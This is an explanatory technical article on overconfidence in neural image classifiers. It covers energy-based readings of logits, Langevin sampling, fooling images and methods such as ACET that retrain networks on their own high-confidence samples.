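# Training classifiers against samples drawn from their own energy function

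## Confidence, energy and sampling in a classifier

Machine-learning methods that train a classifier against samples from its own energy function aim to correct unjustified certainty. A classifier is a function, usually a neural network, that assigns an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers fit it to labelled examples, which determines how it behaves on those examples and on inputs close to them. Its behaviour on other inputs is a by-product of that fit, but it still assigns them a class, often with near certainty. The numbers the network uses to choose a class also define an energy function over all possible inputs. A sampling procedure can use this function to find inputs that look nothing like the training data but that the network rates highly. Further training can then correct how the network responds to those inputs.

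### Softmax and confidence

For an input $x$ and $K$ classes, the last layer of the network outputs $K$ real numbers $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$, known as logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp f_y(x)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp f_k(x)}.$$

The softmax probabilities are positive and sum to one for any logits. The softmax has no term for "none of these", so a handwritten-digit classifier given a photograph of a cat still outputs a probability distribution over the ten digits. The largest of the $K$ probabilities is the confidence. Entropy, $H=-\sum_k p(k\mid x)\log p(k\mid x)$, measures how evenly the probability is spread across the classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when all classes are equally likely. When confidence is near 1, entropy is near 0.

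Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y\mid x)$, averaged over labelled examples $(x,y)$. Inputs from the distribution that produced those examples are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). The loss has no term for OOD inputs, so their softmax probabilities depend on how the network extrapolates.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small three-layer network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, until it misread only 1.69% of test digits. They then fed it random Gaussian noise. Its mean confidence on the noise was 91%, higher than the 86% it averaged on the real digits it misread. They attribute this to the exponential in softmax, since a modest change in the logits produces a large change in the probabilities. With three classes, a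 logit 5 units above the other two gives a confidence of 0.987.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that distance from the data worsens overconfidence in the most common kind of network, which uses rectified linear units (ReLUs). ReLUs pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero, so a network made of them computes a piecewise linear function. Along a straight ray away from the data, the network eventually enters a region where every logit is a linear function of distance. The top logit's lead then grows linearly with distance, and confidence tends to 1 unless the two leading logits grow at the same rate. Pixel values are bounded, so no image can travel arbitrarily far along such a ray, and the noise experiment is more direct evidence for images. *Revealing the Distributional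 Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators* (2021) calls this tendency towards high confidence on some OOD inputs distributional vulnerability.

### Scoring a detector

Confidence may still be a useful warning signal even when it is high on noise, because it may be higher on real digits. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a score and rejects those below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed confidence as the score, and they coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" in the same paper, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

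Detectors are usually evaluated by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random in-distribution input above a random OOD input, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For digits against Gaussian noise, Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained an AUROC of 90% from the same network whose mean confidence on the noise was 91%, so the confidence was misleading as a probability but still useful for ranking inputs.

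AUROC covers every possible threshold, but a detector in use has only one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

### Reading the logits as an energy

Softmax discards part of what the logits contain. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed a use for the discarded part. An energy-based model assigns every input a single number, its energy, and treats low energy as high probability. They took $\exp f_y(x)$ as an unnormalised joint probability of the input $x$ and the label $y$. Summing over the labels leaves a density over inputs alone:

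$$p(x)=\frac{\exp(-E(x))}{Z},\qquad E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp f_k(x),\qquad Z=\int \exp(-E(x))\,dx.$$

Dividing the joint probability by this density cancels $Z$ and gives back softmax exactly, so this interpretation fits the existing classifier without changing the network. The largest term makes up most of the sum inside the logarithm, so the energy is close to minus the largest logit and falls below it by at most $\log K$.

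The normalising constant $Z$ is impractical to compute. A colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. With 256 levels for each number, there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images, and $Z$ sums a contribution from every one. Estimating $Z$ from random images also fails, because narrow regions can dominate the total and random draws almost never land in them. For a ReLU network over unbounded inputs, $Z$ is usually infinite, since some logit grows without limit in some direction. The density therefore makes sense only on a bounded domain, such as the range of legal pixel values. The relative probability of two inputs can still be computed, because $Z$ cancels and input $a$ is $\exp(E(b)-E(a))$ times as probable as input $b$.

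A classifier's predictions do not determine the density implied by its logits. Adding a function $c(x)$ to all $K$ logits leaves the softmax unchanged, because the factor $\exp c(x)$ cancels, but it changes the energy to $E(x)-c(x)$. If $c$ is the same for every input, the density does not change either, since only differences in energy matter, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*. If $c$ varies with $x$, the density changes, and it can become any density $q(x)$. Setting $c(x)=E(x)+\log q(x)$ makes the new energy $-\log q(x)$ and the implied density $q$, without changing any prediction or the training loss. Cross-entropy constrains the differences between logits but not their common level. Grathwohl and colleagues describe that level as an extra degree of freedom, and they train the energy jointly with the classifier to determine it.

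A classifier with three classes is enough to show how far energy and confidence can come apart:

| Logits | Confidence | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | 0.987 | 0.08 | −5.01 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 0.333 | 1.10 | −6.10 |
| (15, 10, 10) | 0.987 | 0.08 | −15.01 |

An input with logits (5, 5, 5) gets equal probability for all three classes, but its energy is lower than that of an input with logits (5, 0, 0), and the implied density makes it about three times as probable. Adding 10 to each logit of (5, 0, 0) gives the last row, which has the same confidence and much lower energy. A search for low-energy inputs may therefore not find high-confidence ones, and a search for high-confidence inputs may not find low-energy ones.

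The logarithm of the confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. For the logits (5, 0, 0), that is $-5.013+5=-0.013$, the logarithm of 0.987. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) derived this identity in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* to explain why confidence can be a poor detector of out-of-distribution inputs. In-distribution inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit, and these differences partly cancel when the two terms are added. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number from another dataset, SVHN, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. This energy difference makes the photograph about 59 times as probable under the implied density.

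Replacing confidence with energy, without retraining the network, lowered the mean FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.04% to 33.01%. Mean AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%. On two of the datasets, AUROC fell while FPR95 improved, from 91.89% to 90.96% for SVHN and from 88.50% to 85.22% for images of textures. Energy was the better score at the one threshold that FPR95 uses, but the two scores were about equally good as overall rankings.

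It is a little surprising that energy works here, since the loss does not determine it. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training pushes down the energy of in-distribution data. This is plausible as a description of what gradient descent tends to do, although the loss does not require it, because of the free shift $c(x)$. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the class probability, minus 1 for the true class. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so gradient steps taken directly on the logits would preserve their sum. Starting from (0, 0, 0), with an energy of −1.10, such steps can open a gap of 5 between the true class and the others only by reaching about (3.33, −1.67, −1.67), where the energy is −3.35. Energy therefore falls as confidence rises because of the path the optimiser takes. Real gradient steps act on weights that all inputs share, so this is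 only a tendency, and it does not ensure that an OOD input will end up with high energy.

An in-distribution image can have high energy because it is hard to classify, so high energy does not prove that an input is foreign. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares two in-distribution test images from CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of the dataset. The first had a confidence of 1.0 and an energy of −32.49, and the second had a confidence of 0.998 and an energy of −14.08. The second image was hard, and the network ranked its true class 27th.

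### Langevin sampling

To sample from $p(x)$ is to produce inputs with frequencies proportional to $\exp(-E(x))$. The unknown $Z$ blocks direct methods, but it does not affect gradients. Since $\log p(x)=-E(x)-\log Z$ and $Z$ is the same for all $x$, the gradient of $\log p(x)$ with respect to the input is just $-\nabla_x E(x)$, which backpropagation can compute. Langevin sampling needs nothing else:

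$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\frac{\alpha}{2}\nabla_x E(x_t)+\epsilon_t,\qquad \epsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\alpha I).$$

The starting point $x_0$ is typically uniform noise over the input domain. Each step updates the pixels while the network's weights stay fixed. In the middle term, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the minus sign moves the input toward lower energy. For a classifier, this direction is $\sum_k p(k\mid x)\nabla_x f_k(x)$, an average of the directions that raise each logit, weighted by the current class probabilities. Once one class dominates, the step mainly raises that class's logit. The last term adds fresh Gaussian noise of variance $\alpha$ to every pixel.

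The noise makes this update a sampler. Without it, the update is gradient descent, which settles at a nearby minimum of the energy, whereas samples from a density should be spread around each minimum, and across different minima, in proportion to the density. For example, the one-dimensional energy $E(x)=x^2/2$ has the standard normal density, with variance 1. Gradient descent alone moves every starting point to 0. With $\alpha=0.1$ and matching noise, the points settle into a distribution with variance 1.03, and the remaining error vanishes as the steps shrink. The drift scales with $\alpha$, while the standard deviation of the noise scales with $\sqrt\alpha$ because the variances of independent random steps add.

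In practice, researchers rarely keep the two terms matched. Grathwohl and colleagues used $\alpha=2$, which calls for noise with a standard deviation of about 1.41, but added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. They did this because, at the proper ratio, the noise swamps the gradient whenever the steps are large enough to be informative. They acknowledge that the result is no longer a valid sampler for the density. Their update is identical to a properly matched one with step size 0.0001 on the energy $20{,}000\,E(x)$. Multiplying the energy by 20,000 raises the density to the 20,000th power, which concentrates almost all the probability near the lowest-energy points. The chain's output is therefore closer to the result of slightly noisy gradient descent than to a draw from $p(x)$.

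Even the matched version is inexact, because finite steps introduce an error. A full implementation corrects it with a further accept-or-reject test (the Metropolis–Hastings step) and a momentum update, but most researchers find that they can leave both out when the steps are small enough, as *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019) reports. The larger difficulty is that a chain takes local steps, so in high dimensions it may need an impractically long time to cross the ridge between two valleys. *A Tale of Two Flows* (2022) calls convergence "hopeless" in many cases, with chains from different starting points never mixing. According to the 2019 paper, however, long chains from a suitable start can still be treated as approximate samples.

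A sampler that stays near its starting points can still expose false certainty, because confidently labelling a piece of static is a fault in the classifier however the search found it. But the sampler reveals only the faults near those points, so finding none is weak evidence that none exist elsewhere.

### Generating inputs and training on them

Searching the input space by gradient and then training on the finds was already familiar from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that flip a classifier's answer. Adversarial training (AT) is the standard defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

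$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for the loss and $\mathcal S$ for the set of allowed perturbations, for instance all those that change no pixel by more than a fixed $\varepsilon$. The inner maximum finds the perturbation of a real example that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights so that the network still gives the perturbed example its original label $y$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum by repeating the update $x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^t+\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)$. Each step moves every pixel by $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the result back into the allowed set around $x$.

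Training against a classifier's own samples has the same alternation, without a true label to preserve and usually without a tight limit on how far the search may go:

1. Hold the weights fixed. Start from noise or from an image, and change the input by Langevin sampling or gradient search until the network assigns it low energy, high confidence or low entropy. The result is a generated sample.
2. Hold the generated sample fixed. Update the weights on the ordinary loss for real examples plus a term that lowers the network's confidence on the sample or raises its energy.

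Updating the network changes the energy landscape, so the search has to start again, and most methods alternate between searching and updating many times. For example, *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from images outside the training distribution, follows the energy gradient downhill without noise, and trains the network to give the resulting images high energy and real ones low energy.

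The choice between energy and confidence matters both in searching for samples and in penalising them. In the three-class example, logits of (5, 5, 5) have lower energy than (5, 0, 0) but higher entropy, so a search for low energy favours the first and a search for low entropy favours the second. In training, a penalty on confidence has to change the differences between logits, but a penalty on energy does not. Subtracting 10 from every logit of (5, 0, 0) raises the energy from −5.01 to 4.99 and leaves the confidence at 0.987, so a network can fully satisfy an energy penalty and still label the sample with near-certainty. That change would help a detector that reads the energy, but not anyone who relies on the softmax output.

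The scheme also assumes that the generated samples are OOD, although no one labels them. *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators* states this assumption explicitly. Its sampling distribution favours inputs with low entropy. The paper calls this distribution an implicit generator because it is defined by the classifier's own parameters, without a separate generative network. Ordinary training images also have low entropy, so the definition doesn't exclude them. The paper argues that most samples will be OOD anyway, because the training data cover a limited set of classes while the samples are diverse. This is plausible for a classifier that hasn't yet been trained this way, since static can score as well as a photograph. It becomes less plausible as the method succeeds, because each round of training removes some of the low-entropy regions away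 from the data, and real images become a larger share of the low-entropy inputs that remain.

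## Fooling images and retraining on them, 2015

Several years before Grathwohl and colleagues read a classifier's logits as an energy, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for images that trained networks would label with near-certainty. They named the results fooling images, and people could not recognise most of them. Their paper, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), appeared at a computer-vision conference in 2015. They also added the fooling images to the training data under a new label, retrained the network and searched again. Retraining failed on handwritten digits and partly worked on photographs.

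### How the search worked

The experiments used two networks that were standard at the time. LeNet classifies MNIST digits and had an error rate of 0.94%. AlexNet classifies photographs from ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, and its top answer was wrong 42.6% of the time. The weights of both networks stayed fixed during the search.

Their main search was an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best image found so far for every class. Each step has three parts:

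1. Pick a stored image at random and mutate it.
2. Run the mutated image through the network to get a probability for each class.
3. Wherever the new image beats the stored one for a class, replace the stored one.

The evolutionary search needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune ran it with two ways of representing an image. In the direct encoding, every pixel value is a separate number that starts as random noise and mutates independently, so the images look like static. In the indirect encoding, a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. A mutation changes the small network and therefore the whole picture, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. The researchers had hoped this encoding would produce recognisable images, but it mostly didn't. The encoding itself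 does not explain this, because visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used CPPNs to breed pictures that people could recognise.

They also used gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise. They computed the gradient of one class's probability with respect to the pixels and adjusted the pixels to raise that probability until confidence reached 99.99%. These images were mostly unrecognisable as well. Shrinking the images slightly towards the average at each step made them easier to recognise, with a mean confidence of 98.6%.

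### How confident the networks were

On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. High confidence was harder to achieve on ImageNet, where CPPN patterns reached a median of 88.11% over the 1,000 classes after 5,000 generations. Images of static reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, but passed 99% for 45 classes.

AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on real validation photographs and 86.7% on those it classified correctly. A confidence threshold of 86.7% would keep half of the correctly classified photographs, but it would also accept the CPPN images for more than half of the classes.

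The CPPN images often had features of the classes the networks assigned to them. The one labelled "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many images repeated the same element, and deleting some of the copies often lowered confidence slightly. "Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" concluded that the networks learn local features more than the overall structure of an object.

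Some of the images also fooled networks that weren't used in the search. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images evolved on either one, but both assigned at least 99% confidence to only 6.1%. A search against the averaged outputs of three different networks still reached 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

### Retraining with an extra class

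Nguyen and colleagues tried to make networks harder to fool by adding a class for fooling images, the 11th for MNIST and the 1,001st for ImageNet. They filled it with CPPN images and trained a network on each enlarged dataset. Half of the images came from the last generation of each search and half from the first, so the class also included patterns that evolution had barely changed. They then ran the CPPN search against the new network, counting only its confidence in the original classes.

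For MNIST they began with 6,000 extra images and added 1,000 from each new search, building fifteen networks: the original and fourteen retrained ones. Retraining gave no lasting protection. The median confidence of the evolved images was 99.99% for the original network, 97.42% for the second and 99.15% for the fifteenth. It fell below 97% only for the fourth network (72.52%) and the seventh (76.13%), and both times it was back above 97% for the next network. By the end, the extra class made up about a quarter of the training set. Retraining did not harm accuracy on real digits, where error stayed between 0.83% and 1.01%.

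For ImageNet, "Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" reports one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images in an added class, about seven times as many images as in an ordinary class. Median confidence on newly generated fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and the error rate on the original validation photographs stayed at 42.6%. Retraining without that imbalance did not prevent fooling.

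*Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* suggests that the MNIST and ImageNet results differed because CPPN patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. Greater exposure to fooling images can't be the reason, because they made up about 9% of the MNIST training set in the first round and less than 1% of the ImageNet one. When tested on 70 recognisable CPPN pictures from PicBreeder, the retrained ImageNet network put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had learned to detect the style of CPPN images in general.

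This supports their explanation, but it also makes the ImageNet result less impressive. The second search used the same kind of pattern that the network had learned to reject, so the drop to 11.7% is weak evidence of how the network would respond to static or to images from gradient ascent. The researchers also collected new images only after a network had finished training, whereas some later methods draw fresh samples repeatedly during fine-tuning.

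### Why a discriminative model has such regions

Nguyen and colleagues attribute fooling images to the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label given an input, by dividing the whole input space among the classes. The region a class receives can be far larger than the area its training examples occupy, so an input far from the region's boundary can get high confidence without resembling those examples.

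Even a one-dimensional classifier can be very confident far from its training data. Suppose class A has its data near $x=-1$ and class B near $x=1$, and training produces the probability $1/(1+e^{-5x})$ for class B. At $x=1$ this probability is 0.993, which is reasonable. At $x=10$, where there is no data, it differs from 1 by about $2\times10^{-22}$. Hein and colleagues later proved a similar result for ReLU networks far from the data.

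High dimension makes the problem worse, because many small contributions add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. Changing every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by $\varepsilon mn$. In a linear model with as many inputs as AlexNet (154,587) and weights of average size 0.01, changing each pixel value by one part in 255 would raise a logit by about 6. The search for a fooling image can make much larger changes, because it can move pixels across their full range. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argues that common designs behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

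A generative model of the joint density $p(x,y)$ would also give $p(x)$, the probability density of the input. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that such a model could discount a confident label when $p(x)$ is low. They couldn't test the idea because the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet. Interpreting the logits as energies gives a $p(x)$ for any classifier, but ordinary training barely constrains that density, so it may not be low for a fooling image.

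### Finding a maximum and sampling

The searches above look for the highest confidence they can reach, which is a different task from sampling. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, put both into one update rule for an image $x$ and a chosen class $c$:

$$x_{t+1}-x_t=a\,\nabla_x\log p(x_t)+b\,\nabla_x\log p(c\mid x_t)+s\,z_t,\qquad z_t\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The $a$ term moves the image towards images that are probable in general, the $b$ term raises the classifier's confidence in class $c$, and $s$ sets the amount of noise. With suitable values, this is approximately a Langevin sampler. Gradient ascent to a fooling image is the case $a=0$, $b=1$ and $s=0$, so nothing keeps the image realistic and no noise spreads out the results. The evolutionary search uses random mutations, but it also keeps only improvements.

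Finding a maximum of the classifier's confidence proves that a confident region exists, but not how large it is. If a region with 99.99% confidence fills one part in $10^{50}$ of the space of images, gradient ascent may still reach it quickly if the slopes around it lead there. A sampler that draws images in proportion to the classifier's confidence would practically never land in it, because the rest of the space has far more total confidence. Nguyen and colleagues found that separate runs produced different kinds of image for the same class, so there are many such regions, but that doesn't settle their total size. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 91% mean confidence on Gaussian noise is a different kind of evidence, because they averaged over random draws.

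Even if retraining had removed 99% of the confident region around the MNIST digits, a good search could still have found images in the remaining 1% with confidence near 99.99%. The MNIST networks may therefore have improved in a way that the experiment could not detect. For ImageNet, the experiment may have overstated the improvement, because large confident regions may have survived in places that the CPPN search rarely reaches.

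Two later papers tried to measure how much of the input space fooling images occupy. In *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) estimated how many of all possible images receive each logit value from a small network that separates handwritten zeros from ones. Their sampler keeps a running count for each logit value and favours values with low counts, which pushes it into rare parts of the space. Real test digits had logits between −20 and 12. The vast majority of possible images had logits near −55, where the network assigns nearly all the probability to one of the two digits. Even in the range where real digits fall, the hundreds of samples they inspected contained no recognisable digit. For this network, then, false certainty covers most of the input space. But they have no proof that the sampler converges, and their run on a larger network, ResNet-18, had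 not finished converging.

In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) used optimisation to search for confident images within random flat slices of the input space. If a search inside a slice of few dimensions reliably finds a confident image, the confident region must extend in many directions. On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input dimensions, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach 50% probability for a chosen class, which gives each class region an effective dimension above 3,000. Effective dimension doesn't measure volume, and a high value isn't a defect in itself, since better-performing and more robust networks had regions of higher dimension.

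### Tests on later networks

Fooling images also work on newer networks. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet, the deeper convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. With the original settings, AlexNet's median confidence on static was only 25.89%, while ViT-B/16's was 95.08%. Raising the limit from 8,000 to 50,000 queries per class increased AlexNet's to 99.91%. The low confidence on static in the original experiment was therefore due more to the short search than to the network's resistance.

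They also introduced a simpler search, which gives the paper its name. It starts from a black image, repeatedly sets one colour value of one random pixel to a random number, and keeps each change that raises confidence in the target class. With 50,000 queries per class, median confidence reached 98.02% on ResNet-50 and 99.61% on ViT-B/16, with less than 4% of the pixels changed. Confidence stayed low for some classes on ResNet-50, where the mean was 79.53%.

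Gupta and colleagues then repeated the retraining with 10,000 fooling images in a 1,001st class. The table gives median confidence in the target class before and after retraining, with the same search budget each time.

| Network | Search | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN patterns | 90.81% | 83.97% |
| AlexNet | Static | 99.91% | 99.72% |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN patterns | 51.62% | 60.05% |
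| ResNet-50 | Static | 79.51% | 2.60% |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN patterns | 79.48% | 75.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | Static | 99.49% | 99.95% |

After retraining, fooling the network became much harder only with static on ResNet-50. The single-pixel search still reached 99.72% on the retrained ResNet-50 and 99.99% on the retrained ViT-B/16, though it needed three times as many queries as before. These results don't overturn the earlier success on ImageNet, because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had trained all the layers.

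Models that answer questions about images can be overconfident even when no one has searched for images that fool them. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which researchers replaced mammograms with blank or unrelated images, or removed them, and offered "none of the above" as an answer. The models' confidence in their chosen answers stayed near 90–100%. Results vary considerably between models, though. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), two of seven models chose "unknown" for about 80% of noisy images, and four did so for at most 3%.

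Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, started with photographs that a network classified correctly and used gradients to alter them by at least a set distance while keeping the label. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's confidence stayed at about 100%. In a five-person pilot, human recognition fell from 85% on the clean images to 8% at the largest distance. Detectors based on confidence or energy flagged none of the altered images at a threshold that flags 5% of clean ones. The energy result is unsurprising, since a search that raises the top logit also tends to lower the energy. Adversarial training did not help either, as a network that withstood 45% of ordinary small-perturbation attacks still kept its label on every altered image.

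## Penalising confidence near noise: ACET and RATIO, 2019-2020

Nguyen and colleagues collected fooling images from a trained network and then retrained on them, whereas Hein and colleagues searched for such inputs during training. At every step, their method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), looks near a noise image for an input that the network labels confidently, and lowers the network's confidence there. They published ACET with their proof that ReLU networks become certain far from the data. The proof limits what ACET, or any other training on images, can achieve.

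### The theorem and its proof

A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. On each region it computes $f(x)=Vx+a$, with a matrix $V$ and a vector $a$ that belong to that region. Row $v_k$ of the matrix determines how fast logit $k$ changes. The theorem assumes that no region's matrix has two identical rows. For almost every input $x$ there is then a class $k$ such that

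$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\frac{\exp f_k(\alpha x)}{\sum_{r=1}^{K}\exp f_r(\alpha x)}=1.$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually reaches one that it never leaves.
2. In that last region, logit $k$ equals $\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest $\langle v_k,x\rangle$. Because the rows differ, two classes can tie for the largest value only on a set of inputs with zero volume, which is why the theorem covers "almost every" input.
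3. The probability of class $k^*$ is $1/\big(1+\sum_{k\neq k^*}\exp(\alpha\langle v_k-v_{k^*},x\rangle+a_k-a_{k^*})\big)$. Every inner product in the sum is negative, so every exponential shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows.

With ten classes, confidence reaches 99.9% once the top logit leads each of the others by about 9.1. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence that divides all the logits by a constant, only delays this, because the lead still grows without limit.

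The proof does not depend on the training data or the loss, so it applies to any weights training produces, except those that give identical rows in the outermost regions. Hein and colleagues know of no way to enforce identical rows. The result does not hold for a radial basis function network, in which each logit is a weighted sum of bumps $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2)$ centred on the training examples $x_l$. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the logits and the class probabilities are nearly equal.

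### How ACET works

Images have bounded pixel values, so the theorem does not rule out low confidence on every image that contains no recognisable object. ACET aims for this with a procedure close to adversarial training:

1. Make a noise image. Half the time, shuffle the pixels of a training image, and otherwise draw every pixel at random. Blur the result and stretch its contrast back to the full range.
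2. Use projected gradient descent to search around the noise image for the point where the network is most confident in any class. On a scale from 0 to 1, no pixel value may move by more than 0.3. The search takes 40 steps of 0.0075, just enough to reach that limit.
3. Update the weights to lower the confidence at that point, while fitting the real examples as usual.

The full loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_{CE}(y_i,f(x_i))+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{z}\Big[\max_{\lVert u-z\rVert_\infty\le 0.3}\ \log\max_{k}\,p(k\mid u)\Big],$$

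where $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $z$ is a noise image. The second term is lowest when all $K$ classes are equally likely at the point $u$. Hein and colleagues set $\lambda=1$ and filled half of every batch with noise.

A change of 0.3 per pixel value is about ten times 8/255, a common limit in adversarial training on small photographs. A search that wide around a real photograph could alter what the picture shows, but a noise image has no true class to preserve. Hein and colleagues argue that the search region around a noise image almost never contains a real image. ACET therefore has a better reason to treat its samples as OOD than a method that searches freely for confident inputs.

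### What the search adds

To isolate the effect of the search, Hein and colleagues also trained networks on the same noise without step 2, a method they call CEDA. The table gives the mean confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. "Noise after search" refers to the most confident points found by a 200-step search within the same distance of each noise image. This search was five times as long as the one in training.

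| Test inputs | Ordinary training | Noise without search (CEDA) | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise after search | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| SVHN house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classroom photographs (LSUN) | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | 75.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% |

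Training on plain noise (CEDA) brought confidence on plain noise down to 10%, the minimum for ten classes, but left confident points close to almost every noise image. ACET removed nearly all the confident points that the longer search could find, and its error rate was 8.44%, against 8.87% for ordinary training. Searching during training was not always necessary, since on MNIST mean confidence after the longer search was 10.2% for CEDA and 16.2% for ACET.

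ACET made almost no difference to the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on photographs of things it had not been trained on. AUROC for the classroom photographs fell slightly, from 87.2% to 85.8%. ACET helped more when the training data looked less like the test outliers. For a network trained on SVHN house numbers, it cut mean confidence on the classroom photographs from 72.2% to 14.8%. Training on blurred noise may teach a network to reject inputs that lack the structure of its training images, but photographs of classrooms share much of that structure with CIFAR-10's photographs of trucks.

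Hein and colleagues also tested the theorem by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until confidence reached 99.9%. For CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1 after ordinary training and 45.3 after ACET. For MNIST it rose from 1.5 to $3\times10^{15}$, and for CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. ACET moved the region of near-certainty further out in most cases but did not remove it.

The multiplied images had pixel values outside the legal range of 0 to 1, so they then clipped the values back into it. With ordinary training, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still had a confidence above 95% on every dataset. ACET reduced this to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but only to 50.2% on SVHN. At the SVHN network's median factor of 49.8, clipping sets about 98% of the pixel values to the maximum, so a typical failure there is an almost white image, unlike the blurred noise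 used in training. Such an image lies inside the legal range, where the theorem does not make high confidence unavoidable.

### Samples from the edge of the data

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, had already tried samples that lie much closer to the real data than noise does. They produced them with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator $G$ turns random numbers into images and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. They trained both alongside the classifier on one joint loss:

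$$\min_G\max_D\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{\text{in}}[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)]+\beta\,\mathbb E_{G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal U\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big]+\mathbb E_{\text{in}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb E_{G}[\log(1-D(x))].$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution $\mathcal U$ to the classifier's output, which is zero when all classes are equally likely. The last two are the usual GAN loss, which rewards the generator for images that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator also has to keep the second term low, so it should produce nearly realistic images at the edge of the training distribution, which the classifier cannot assign to a class.

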